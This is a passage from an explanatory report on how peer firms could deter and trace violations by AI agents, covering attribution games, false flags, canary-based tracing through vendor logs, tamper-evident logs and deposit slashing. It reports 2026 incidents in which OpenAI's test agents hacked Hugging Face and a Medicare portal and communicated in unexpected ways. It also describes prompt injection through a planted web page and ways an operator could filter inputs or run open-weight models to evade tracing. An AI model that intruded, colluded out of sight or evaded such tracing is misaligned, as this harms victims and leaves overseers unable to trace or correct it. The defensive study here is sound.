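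Arden therefore can't plan its deterrence one partner at a time. If it watched only Brook because Brook had more to gain, Calder could steal freely, and Calder's thefts would make it harder to blame Brook for its own. Conversely, if a barrier kept Brook's agent away from the price list completely, any real theft would point to Calder, which would strengthen Arden's threat against Calder without any change in Arden's evidence.

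### When better attribution helps, and when it backfires

Better attribution can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on which errors it removes.

| Change in Arden's attribution | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects break-ins it used to miss, and the culprit is clear | stronger | The culprit faces punishment and no other evidence becomes less clear |
| Raises fewer false alarms | stronger | Each alarm is more likely to have a culprit |
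| Detects more break-ins, with culprits as hard to identify as before | stronger | A larger share of alarms is real |
| Stops detecting break-ins that it couldn't trace well enough to punish | stronger | Those break-ins no longer confuse the evidence against others |
| Detects break-ins it used to miss, but the culprit is hard to identify | may weaken | The new cases confuse the evidence against others |
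| Refines evidence that was already enough for punishment | may weaken | A suspect looks more innocent when the new evidence is missing |

The fourth row means that knowing less can improve deterrence. After the 1998 error, the United States had reason to doubt that it could tell an Iraqi attack from the work of independent hackers. If that doubt stopped it from responding to real Iraqi attacks, the United States would have deterred Iraq better had it never noticed the hackers. This result applies only to deterrence, since Arden would still want to know about every break-in so that it could repair the gap.

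An example in the same paper illustrates the fifth row. In it, Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of all attacks. Then it improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack, but the Israeli attacks it used to miss now look like Saudi ones.

| Attack by | Missed | Looks Israeli | Looks Saudi |
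|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | none |
| Israel, after the improvement | none | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel takes 80% of its chances to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli is Israeli 76% of the time, so Iran retaliates in both cases. After the improvement, attacks that look Saudi are Saudi only 38% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every chance. As a result, attacks that look Israeli are Israeli only 62% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating for those too, and both countries end up attacking at every chance.

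The sixth row can apply even with a single suspect. Suppose the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only some North Korean attacks. An intrusion that comes from a North Korean server but lacks the code now looks more like a false alarm than it did before. If North Korea kept attacking 25% of the time, as it did before the discovery, the chance that such an intrusion is real would drop from 50% to 40%, which is too low for the United States to retaliate. North Korea responds by attacking more often, until its rate reaches 33% and retaliation is worthwhile again. Arden could have the same problem if it learned to recognise a habit that Brook's agent shows in only some of its break-ins.

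All these results assume that the attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. If Arden improved its evidence in complete secrecy, Brook and Calder wouldn't change their behaviour, so the improvement could only help Arden.

### False flags

An attacker can also create doubt deliberately by making its attack look like someone else's, which is called a false-flag operation. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a convenient choice because people already suspected it after its hack of Sony Pictures. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools in the Middle East. These cases fit the theory, but they can't show how many attacks Russia would have made without such cover.

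To find out whom an attacker would imitate, Baliga and colleagues let one attacker in the model disguise itself as any of the others. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate an attacker that attacks often, that is easy to copy, or whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. The last preference arises because the more reliably Arden can recognise Brook's agent, the more convincing a trace of that agent is, and the more Calder gains by planting one.

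A bad reputation can also help the party that has it. Because many people suspect China of cyberattacks, other attackers have a reason to work through Chinese computers, and a Chinese attacker can claim that somebody else used those computers for the attack. If Arden accused Brook, Brook could similarly reply that Calder had framed it, and the reply would be most believable when Brook was the obvious suspect.

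In the model, a disguise only helps its user escape punishment. Competing companies would also have a motive to get a rival punished, though this is an inference, not one of the paper's results. If Arden suspended Brook for a theft by Calder, Calder would have the prices and would have damaged a rival. Calder might even plant evidence of a break-in by Brook without stealing anything.

### New punishments and rules announced in advance

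In this model, a defender always deters better if it gains a new punishment that does more damage than all its existing ones. Adding a milder punishment can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it when it would otherwise have used a severe one.

Suppose Arden gains 50 by fully suspending a guilty partner and loses 50 by fully suspending an innocent one, so it acts when it is more than 50% sure of the partner's guilt. It then introduces a one-week suspension, which gains it 40 if the partner is guilty and loses it 10 if the partner is innocent. Arden now prefers the short suspension when it is between 20% and 80% sure. If a partner loses 300 from a full suspension and 50 from a short one, a partner that Arden is 70% sure about now loses 50 instead of 300, while one that it is 40% sure about loses 50 instead of nothing. Deterrence could become stronger or weaker, depending on how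 often each level of certainty arises.

Small punishments were useful earlier because they fit small violations. The model leaves out that benefit because it has only one size of attack. It also leaves out retaliation by a punished attacker, which matters a great deal between peers. The finding that more damaging punishments always help is therefore a poor reason for Arden to acquire the means to wreck Brook's systems.

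Arden might do better by announcing in advance when it will punish. If the defender can bind itself to a rule, every attacker in the model attacks less often. Under the best rule, the defender punishes more often after strong evidence but may punish less often after weak evidence. In one example, a defender facing a single attacker may see a weak signal, which is as likely with an attack as without one, or a strong signal, which is three times as likely with an attack. Without a binding rule, the defender punishes half the time after either signal. With the best rule, it punishes 75% of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. The attacker then gives up its less valuable attacks, which makes the weak signal even weaker evidence of an attack.

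This counts against a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, who wrote in 2010 that governments should be held responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. If Arden likewise punished Brook for any break-in through Brook's machines, Calder would have more reason to attack through them. Baliga and colleagues also advise against aiming threats mainly at the most aggressive adversaries, as they think American cyber strategy did in 2018. A stronger threat deters most when the attacker is nearly undecided about attacking and its attacks are easy to trace. If Brook would gain so much from the price list that no realistic punishment would deter it, Arden should direct its extra threats at Calder.

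### Claims that nobody can check

An agent's ability to retaliate may be as hard to observe as the culprit's identity, because demonstrating it could show the other side what to block. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) examines whether claims of strength alone can deter. Its model has a single possible attacker, so the defender is unsure whether an attack took place, rather than who carried it out.

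Defenders won't stay completely honest about their strength, because if attackers believed every claim, a weak defender would gain by calling itself strong or, in some conditions, a strong one would gain by calling itself weak. But their claims can still carry some information. In a numerical case from an earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one does so 44% of the time. The probability of attack is then 72%, compared with 77% when claims carry no information, and the defender's expected loss is 0.30 instead of 0.36, on a scale where an unanswered attack is a loss of 1.

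With other numbers, claims raise the probability of attack from 26% to 73%, yet the defender's expected loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249. Welburn and colleagues call this anti-deterrence. The loss falls because the defender retaliates by mistake less often when attacks are more common, and because the additional attacks mostly hit strong defenders. This result depends on the defender recovering much of its loss by retaliating, up to 90% in this case. Arden can't recover the secrecy of its prices by punishing Brook, so it has little reason to invite attacks.

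The same model has no equilibrium in which the attacker never attacks, if a strong defender's punishment outweighs the attacker's gain. If attacks stopped entirely, every alarm would be false, the defender would stop retaliating, and attacking would become safe again. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can avoid this problem if they all carry out punishments even after probable false alarms, as the firms do in Green and Porter's cartel. A defender that looks only at the latest alarm has no reason to punish when that alarm is probably false.

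### Conflict when nobody knows who started it

Doubt can also prolong a conflict after it has begun. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that would both prefer peace but aren't sure of each other. Each group has a small probability h of being hostile by nature. The groups take turns to act, and each mistakes a friendly act for a hostile one with probability e. The group acting next sees only the other's latest apparent move and doesn't know how the conflict began.

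A single misreading can therefore start a long conflict. Arden thinks that Brook has attacked and responds with hostility. Brook doesn't know that it is seeing a response, so it concludes that Arden is hostile and acts accordingly. But as time passes, it becomes more likely that an accident has happened at some point, and hostility reveals less about the other side's nature. After t rounds since the last fresh start, a side that sees hostility believes that the other is hostile by nature with probability

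h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − (1 − e)ᵗ))

With h = 0.1 and e = 0.05, this belief is 69% after one round but only 25% after eight. Suppose a side that acts friendly gains 3 if the other side does the same and loses 7 if it doesn't, while mutual hostility gives both sides 0. Acting friendly is then worth trying once the belief falls below about 26%, so any conflict ends in the eighth round, and peace lasts until the next misreading.

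Making misreadings rarer reduces conflict less than one would expect. If e falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the share of rounds in which two peaceful sides see hostility falls only from 20% to 15%. Conflicts start less often, but apparent hostility becomes stronger evidence of real hostility, and a fresh start comes only every 32 rounds. Even if misreadings became extremely rare, the share would stay near 14%. Removing conflict almost completely would require both very rare misreadings and very little initial fear of a hostile opponent.

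If one side learned that its own act had started the conflict, it would know that the other's hostility was only a response, and it would make peace. Arden can't learn this from its own log, however good, because the log records what Arden did and saw but not how Brook interpreted it. In a later survey, *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024), the same economists use "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about what an adversary has perceived, and argue that research on conflict has neglected it. Arden and Brook could reduce this uncertainty by telling each other about every alarm, but if Brook were guilty, it would also learn what Arden can detect.

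### When every party can attack and defend

The model of several suspects treats attackers and defender as separate, but Arden, Brook and Calder can each be both. Baliga and colleagues discuss this case briefly without solving it. If Brook steals from Arden and Arden wrongly blames Calder, Arden punishes Calder. If Calder traces the punishment to Arden, it may hit back, and Brook's theft has then started a fight between two companies that had no part in it. If Calder can't tell who hit it, it may do nothing, in which case misattribution stops the conflict from spreading.

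That firewall would probably be weak where agents rely on deterrence. This is an inference from how threats work, since the paper doesn't model it. A punishment discourages later thefts only if the punished company knows who imposed it and why. Arden would therefore announce a suspension, and if Calder were wrongly punished, it would know whom to blame. Arden could hide its part by secretly damaging Calder's systems, but then Calder wouldn't learn that stealing from Arden leads to punishment. The secret damage would also be a violation itself, and would make Arden a more plausible suspect in other companies' unsolved break-ins.

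### When the suspects are copies of one model

Brook's and Calder's agents may run on the same AI model. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attribution may become harder if many attackers use similar AI tools, or if AI can imitate another attacker's style. It also notes that AI may make attribution easier because it can process large amounts of complex information, and does not settle which effect will be larger.

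The formula for suspicion extends this argument, though what follows is inference. If the agents of n companies are copies with the same opportunities and motives, Arden can tell from their methods which model was responsible but not which company. Each company's share of suspicion is then 1/n. To become 75% sure that one company is guilty, Arden needs a clue at least 3(n − 1) times as likely if that company is guilty as if any other is.

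| Possible culprits | Share of suspicion each | Expected punishment, if proportional to suspicion (full suspension = 300) | Strength of clue needed for 75% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 150 | 3 times |
| 10 | 10% | 30 | 27 times |
| 100 | 1% | 3 | 297 times |

Because the agents attack in the same way, a clue that strong would have to come from something that differs between the companies, such as the account an agent used. Copies also make it less safe to assume that only one attacker acts at a time. If ten agents on the same model discover the same vulnerability on the same day, several may break in at once, and Arden may mistake their combined traces for those of one intruder.

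Similarity has one advantage for the defender. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that a defender whose system is like the attacker's could inspect its own system to learn how the attacker would respond to defences or provocations. Arden could test its own agent to see which threats would stop a copy in Brook's position, but the test would be less reliable if Brook had given its agent different instructions or tools.

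Arden could also threaten to suspend all its partners after any theft, much as a price war hurts every member of Green and Porter's cartel. It would then not need to identify the thief. But suspending all ten partners for six weeks would cost Arden 3,000, so the threat is harder to believe than one against a single company. It also works only while each agent expects the others not to break in. An agent that thinks another copy has probably broken in already expects to be suspended whatever it does, so it can take the prices at no extra risk.

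## Tracing a violation to an AI agent

Arden wouldn't need to threaten all its partners if it could find out whose agent copied the price list. An investigation might identify one running instance of an agent, the AI model behind it, the account that paid for the model, or the operator who deployed the agent. Most operators don't run the model on their own machines. Their agents send text over the internet to a vendor that hosts the model, which records each call under a customer's account.

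| Level | What an investigator learns | What someone can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | which copy of the agent acted, and on which task | stop that copy |
| Model | which model wrote the agent's messages or code | ask the developer to correct the model |
| Vendor account | which customer's calls drove the agent | suspend the account |
| Operator | which person or company deployed the agent | sue them or stop dealing with them |

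Arden shares lorry loads with companies, so it needs to know which company operated the agent. Stopping one instance achieves little if Brook can start another within seconds. Identifying the model rules out companies that use a different one, but it doesn't distinguish Brook from Calder if both use the same model.

Correctly identifying an agent's operator may not reveal who caused the violation. Suppose Calder hides an instruction in a web page, and Brook's agent reads the instruction and follows it, sending Arden's prices to Calder. The agent instance and the account would both trace back to Brook as the operator, even though Calder caused the theft.

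### Why neither side can trace the agent alone

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, argue that the evidence linking an agent to its operator is split between the target's logs and the model vendor's logs. Arden's logs show which files the intruder opened and which internet addresses it came from, but not which vendor hosts its model or which account it uses. The vendor's logs contain the text that went into and out of the model, with the time, session and account. But the vendor can't see what the agent did with the model's answers, because the agent's tools run on Brook's machines.

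Arden therefore doesn't know whom to ask, and the vendor can't tell which of the many sessions active at the time was responsible. This problem arose in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face found the intrusion and OpenAI found strange behaviour in its own test, but neither knew these were the same event until their investigations connected.

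Investigators can often close the same gap for human intruders with payment records, platform data and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for single cases. They are concerned about volume, because one operator can run many agents at once, and the agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them.

### Planting text for the agent to read

Their solution is to plant distinctive text, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the text to its model, so a copy ends up in the vendor's logs under the operator's account. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, searches those logs for the canary on the victim's behalf.

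1. The authority plants the canary. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply send it one. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the canary there, with an alarm that records when someone opens the file.
2. The authority sends the canary to each participating vendor, along with a narrow range of times around the moment when the agent read it.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that period. The authority sees nothing of unrelated customers' conversations.
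4. The vendor produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or pass the list to the authority for legal action.

Arden could put an invented reference number, such as RX-5K2P81, in a file beside the price list. If Brook's agent opened the file, the number would appear in the vendor's log within seconds. If the agent never opened it, Arden would learn nothing but wouldn't accuse anyone wrongly.

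Any passage the agent read also counts as a canary if it is long enough to be unique within the search period. Arden might therefore be able to trace a theft by asking vendors to search for a passage from the stolen list itself. Arden would need to know roughly when the agent read the list, and the vendor would need to have kept its logs.

### When the operator tries to hide

An exact string is easy to remove. Brook could run a filter that rewrites everything its agent reads before the text reaches the vendor, which would remove RX-5K2P81 along with every other odd-looking code. Against such an operator, the authority instead plants properties of the content that usually survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood, the subject of a document or the layout of a page.

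Many sessions contain an angry caller, so that property alone can't identify the agent. The authority therefore draws k properties at random from a list of n, keeps the draw secret from the operator, and tells the vendor to report any session that shows at least m of them. Suppose the list has 30 properties, as in the conversation tests, and the authority plants five and requires three matches. If Brook knows the list but not the draw, it must remove 28 properties to be certain of escaping. If it removes a fixed set of 15, it escapes half the time. The designers also choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so that removing them makes it perform worse.

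Chocron and colleagues tested this with synthetic conversations, real web pages and a small AI agent that attacked 15 purpose-built websites to recover hidden codes. When nobody filtered the input, searching for exact strings worked almost perfectly. The vendor's search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in the attacked sites' responses. The table shows the results for properties, five of which were planted each time.

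| Setting | Matches required | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after rewriting of listed properties | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Attacks on websites | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rephrasing did little to help an evader. One that knew the list did much better, escaping four times out of five in conversations. Web pages were harder to clean because their headings, menus and body text all repeat the page's purpose.

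Evasion also damaged what the agent read. In a separate test with nine planted properties, rewriting lowered the detection rate in conversations only to 84.7%, but it more than doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of their names and numbers. In a test of the website-attacking agent with six planted properties, rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. These tests used more properties than the tests in the table, so they don't show how much damage the successful evasion in conversations would have done.

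An evader can also discard everything that might contain a canary. To avoid every match under stricter settings, it would have had to discard 84% of ordinary conversations or 46% of ordinary web pages. That would ruin a scam that depends on talking to many victims. Brook's agent is trying to get only one file, so it might accept losing much of what it reads elsewhere.

### From a match to an accusation

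Even a small error rate can produce many false matches, because the vendor searches many sessions. If 10,000 other sessions are active during the search period, an error rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches, and a given match has less than a 1% chance of being the right one. To narrow the matches, the authority can repeat the procedure with a new random draw and keep only the sessions that match every time.

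| Searches | Chance that the right session matches every time | Expected false matches among 10,000 | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 150 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 93% | 2.3 | 29% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.03 | 96% |

If Arden must be 75% sure before it punishes, as in the previous section, it needs three searches. This assumes that the errors are independent. A session that happens to contain many of the listed properties may match repeatedly, so the real improvement would be smaller. The intruder must also stay long enough to read three canaries. Exact strings avoid false matches, since a random identifier practically never appears in two places by chance.

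The measured rates are uncertain too. The marked web pages and website attacks were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text to work with, and Chocron and colleagues didn't test how much this affected the results. They used only 150 sessions to measure the error rate for website attacks.

A match shows only that a session read the planted text, and an innocent agent could have come across the same file. A match on a canary next to the price list, behind Arden's access controls, is therefore much better evidence than a match on one on a public page.

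### What the search needs from the vendor

The protocol works only if the vendor keeps accurate logs, searches them honestly and doesn't warn its customer. Chocron and colleagues assume all of this and leave dishonest vendors out of scope. The assumption is most doubtful when the vendor's own agent is the suspect. OpenAI was both vendor and operator in the Hugging Face incident, so a search would have meant asking OpenAI to look for evidence against itself.

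An operator can avoid this kind of tracing by running an open-weight model on its own machines, since it then makes no calls to a vendor and leaves no vendor log. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones in AISI's tests, so Brook could do this by accepting a slightly weaker agent. The more reliably vendors traced violations, the more reason Brook would have to do so.

A vendor that can trace and suspend both companies' agents has some authority over them, and the more reliably it does this, the less Arden and Brook are peers.

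### Identifiers for agents

Tracing would be easier if agents carried identification. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the instance available to whoever deals with it. With such an identifier, Arden could look up who deployed Brook's agent when it asked for a delivery slot, and could later report that instance if it caused harm.

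Some existing credentials help trace an action to an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) mentions login tokens and the keys that programs use to access online services. Internet addresses also help, but they may not reliably identify an instance, since many agents can share an address. The same paper suggests that counterparties could refuse to deal with agents that have no identifier. This is easiest for a service that only agents use, because a service that also has human customers can't turn away everyone without an agent's identifier.

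Identifiers and canaries suit different situations. An identifier is available from the start and requires no search, but it works only if the agent presents it. Brook's agent will show its identifier at Arden's booking interface, where it has consent to enter, but will leave it out when it exploits a flaw in the data store. A thief could also present an identifier stolen from Calder unless a secret key protects it. A canary needs no cooperation from the agent or its operator, but it does need a vendor's log.

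Identifiers also put honest agents at risk, because an attacker could use them to target a particular agent or its user. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in November 2025 that identifier schemes were at an early stage and that it was too soon to say whether they would work at scale or resist tampering.

### Records that any peer can check

If Arden shows Calder good evidence against Brook, Calder may wonder whether Arden invented it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) designed *PeerReview*, a system that removes this doubt for some violations. In it, computers that don't trust each other keep logs that any of them can check, and an honest computer can always defend itself against a false accusation.

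Suppose Brook has a lorry with room for ten pallets, and Brook's agent promises eight places to Arden and five to Calder. Each promise looks acceptable by itself, and Brook could deny having made the other one. PeerReview would expose the agent as follows.

1. Each agent signs its messages with a private key that only it holds.
2. Each agent logs every message it sends or receives. Each entry has a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so a change to an old entry would alter every later hash.
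3. A sender attaches a signed copy of its latest hash to each message, and the receiver sends back one of its own with the receipt. Neither can now rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting its own signature.
4. Other agents act as witnesses. They collect the signed hashes and ask Brook for the log entries that connect them. If Brook keeps one log for Arden and another for Calder, no single chain of entries contains both hashes.
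5. The witnesses also run a reference copy of Brook's software on the logged inputs. If the reference copy would have refused Calder's request, the difference proves that Brook's agent broke the rules.

Calder can repeat each check, so it doesn't have to trust Arden. Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish proof from suspicion. An agent that fails to answer a request may be hiding something or may have a bad connection, so the others only suspect it, and they withdraw the suspicion when it answers. An honest agent is never proven guilty, so in the earlier model of repeated dealings, the false-alarm rate for proven faults is zero. Agents can therefore safely threaten to end cooperation permanently over a proven fault.

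Honest agents have this protection whoever the witnesses are, but a dishonest agent is sure to be caught only if at least one of its witnesses is honest. In a network of 1,000 agents of which up to a tenth are dishonest, each agent needs 100 witnesses to guarantee this. With six randomly chosen witnesses per agent, the chance that some agent has only dishonest witnesses is about one in 1,000. The difference matters because the number of messages in the strictest version of PeerReview grows with the square of the network's size, which limits it to some hundreds of computers.

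The check by reference software is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and language models usually generate text partly at random. Arden and Brook could record the model's answers as inputs and check only the ordinary software around the model. They could then prove that Brook's agent sent something its model never produced, but not that the model should have produced something else.

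PeerReview also misses any misbehavior that doesn't affect a message an honest computer receives. If Brook's and Calder's agents agree to hide an exchange between themselves, Arden's logs contain no trace of it. False reports about the outside world are hard to catch too, such as a faulty weather station reporting a gale in a light breeze. And an agent can follow the written rules while defeating their purpose. If Brook's agent persuades Arden's to reveal its prices, and no rule forbids the question, the log will show that both agents followed the rules.

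This scheme works badly for break-ins, because an intruder has no reason to sign the request that exploits a flaw. If Arden's software accepts unsigned requests, the theft leaves no proof that others would have to believe. If the software rejects them, Arden has built a barrier, and the log is useful only for the requests that get past it.

### Deposits that a proof can forfeit

Proof-of-stake networks use signed records to punish violations automatically. Their members maintain a shared ledger, usually of payments in a digital currency. Anyone can deposit some of the currency to become a validator, a member that votes on which version of the ledger is correct. A dishonest validator might vote for two conflicting versions, which could let someone spend the same coins twice.

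Buterin and Griffith (2017) designed such a system for Ethereum in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*. Validators vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals in the ledger. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint to a later one and must follow two rules.

- A validator may not cast two different votes whose later checkpoints are at the same height in the ledger.
- A validator may not cast a vote that starts and ends within the span of another of its votes.

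Two signed votes that break either rule are complete proof of a violation. Whoever finds them can submit them to the network, which takes the validator's whole deposit and pays the finder a small fee. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) notes that in most current networks a pair of conflicting signatures is enough, so honest validators don't have to communicate to produce the evidence.

The design makes a successful attack expensive. A checkpoint needs votes from validators holding two thirds of all deposits. If two conflicting checkpoints at the same height both get enough votes, validators holding at least one third of all deposits must have voted for both, because two thirds plus two thirds exceeds the total by one third. The second rule extends this result to checkpoints at different heights. Anyone who reads the votes can identify these validators, and they lose everything they deposited. *Commitment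 Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) calls this property accountable safety. The paper's definition also requires that the proof of a violation practically never identifies an honest validator.

Validators can be anonymous because the network doesn't need to find the person behind a key. It already holds the deposit, so a punished validator can't refuse to pay, and the software imposes the loss without anyone risking retaliation. A validator that returns under a new name must make a new deposit. Detection is nearly certain once both votes are public, so the penalty needn't be much larger than the gain from the violation.

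The threat lasts only while the network holds the deposit. Buterin and Griffith therefore lock it for about four months after a validator leaves. After that, former validators could sign a false version of old history without losing anything, so users have to check the ledger every month or two and refuse to replace checkpoints they have already accepted. *Too Late to Slash* adds that a penalty applies only within one agreed history. If the ledger splits, a validator may lose its deposit in one version and keep it in the other.

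Ethereum now punishes isolated faults lightly and simultaneous ones heavily. According to eth2book.info's *Part 2*, an offender immediately loses 1/32 of its balance, up to 1 ETH. It later loses a further percentage of its balance, equal to three times the percentage of all deposits held by offenders over a period of about 36 days. If offenders held a tenth of all deposits, each would lose about another 30%, and if they held a third, each would lose everything. This would suit agents that run on the same model, since copies that all break a rule at once do the most harm. It would also punish honest operators severely if their software shared a fault.

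In practice, the penalties have mostly punished mistakes. eth2book.info attributes every known case but one to operators who ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps as a backup, so that both signed votes. In September 2025, 40 validators lost part of their deposits in a single event, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. One of them lost 0.3 ETH, worth about $1,300, and similar losses for all 40 would total about $52,000. A loss of 0.3 ETH is less than the initial penalty of 1/32 of a full deposit, so the current rate may be lower. The proof in such a case correctly shows that two votes conflict, but not whether anyone meant to cheat.

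Arden, Brook and Calder could use the same arrangement for lorry space. Each would make a deposit and lose it if it signed two promises that together exceeded a lorry's capacity. The arrangement wouldn't protect Arden's price list, because a thief can copy a file without signing two contradictory statements.

### How long tracing took in 2026

Two incidents in 2026, both involving agents that OpenAI was testing, show how long it can take to trace an AI agent's act to the company behind it. The first involved Hugging Face, and its dates come from Fortune (2026), Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The second involved a public website for Australian Medicare statistics, and its dates come from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

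| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' first act | 9 July | 18 June |
| Victim learned of the intrusion | about 11 July | after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI connected the act with its agents | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of the intrusion | 16 July | late September |
| Delay from first act to telling the victim | 11 days | 84 days |

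Tom's Hardware dates the Hugging Face attack from 11 July, which means it took about ten days to trace. Part of the delay arose because the evidence was split between Hugging Face and OpenAI. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI contacted it to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. Willison reports that OpenAI recognised the connection only four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it already had.

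In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before anyone was investigating. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI discovered the activity in August while reviewing its models' behaviour. OpenAI then spent further weeks on what it called "validating and investigating the facts". Its email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day.

Neither case shows how long it would take to trace an operator that wanted to stay hidden. OpenAI was both vendor and operator, held the logs, and confirmed that the agents were its own. The table can't include violations that nobody traced, so the delays don't measure how often tracing succeeds. If Brook's agent had copied the Medicare files and Brook had kept quiet, the entry for telling the victim might still be empty.

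Much of the detail also depends on what OpenAI chose to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only for 7 to 13 July. OpenAI lists earlier signs in its own technical report. In May, its agents used Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, to communicate with each other in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage.

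Hugging Face also had to correct its account of who else was involved. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that on 30 July the company clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests, had taken no part in OpenAI's deployment. An outside test system in the case belonged to a third party whose identity was still unknown.

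## Whether AI agents respond to the threat of punishment

Suppose Arden can prove through tracing that Brook's agent copied the price list. If Arden suspends the load-sharing, Brook loses money, but Brook's managers may never have wanted the theft. The agent decided to open the file, so the threat of suspension could have directly prevented the theft only by influencing that decision.

### What punishment can take from an agent

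Punishment can take away an AI agent's access to other systems, its resources, its reputation or its continued operation, but there are ways to avoid each of these losses.

| What the agent loses | How others could take it | How the agent or its operator could avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Arden cancels its keys to the booking interface | open a new account |
| Resources | partners keep its deposit or stop renting it compute | hold nothing that anyone can seize |
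| Reputation | Arden reports the theft to other companies | return under a new name |
| Continued operation | Brook or the vendor shuts it down | start another copy |

Punishment threatens an agent with future losses, and many AI agents have little future to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that an AI agent has no career or professional standing to protect and that prison can't deter it. Its language model often keeps no memory between calls, so any continuity comes from the software that developers build around the model. Engineers may retrain the model or shut it down after a violation, but DeBardeleben regards this as engineering, because nobody has given the agent a stake in what happens next. A scientist who hides a failed check, by contrast, knows beforehand that discovery could end their career.

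Johnson's *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for rules among agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, adds that an agent punished in one round may have no memory of it in the next. Generous, Cook and Pruet warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that a powerful AI outside human control would have different motives from ours and "might be impossible to deter or threaten".

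Memory matters less than this suggests, because deterrence works before a violation. Brook's agent needs to know about the threat when it decides, even if it doesn't remember an earlier punishment, and Arden can arrange that by putting a warning where the agent will read it. Getting the warning to change the agent's decision is harder. DeBardeleben points out that a system can predict that an action will cause trouble later and still choose it, if its deployment rewards finishing the task strongly enough. Experiments can test whether that happens, but some ways of using punishment don't depend on the agent caring about it.

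### Punishing the operator

Arden can threaten Brook. People already hold the makers and users of autopilots and medical devices responsible in this way. DeBardeleben thinks this reply is partly right, because organisations decide how much authority an agent gets. But the threat of a penalty influences the agent only if the organisation changes the agent or its permissions beforehand.

Suppose Brook doesn't want its agent to steal, but there is a 20% chance each year that it will. Arden would catch half of such thefts and impose a suspension that costs Brook 300, so Brook expects to lose 30 a year. A monitoring tool that halved the chance of theft would save Brook 15, so Brook wouldn't buy it for 20. If the suspension cost 600, the tool would save 30 and Brook would buy it. In this example, the threat gives Brook a reason to restrain its own agent, even though it never deters the agent itself.

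Courts can apply the same pressure. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. Blycha and colleagues argue that such legal processes are too slow for the number of actions agents take, and that existing technical protocols can show that someone authorised an agent but not who is legally responsible for it. A court that can punish OpenAI also has authority over it, which peers by definition do not have over each other.

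### Giving the agent something to lose

Another reply is to change the agent's situation so that it has something to lose. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the difficulty of identifying which agent to punish. In its opening story, a householder asks an assistant to speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI calls because at least one of these agents has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many actors there were.

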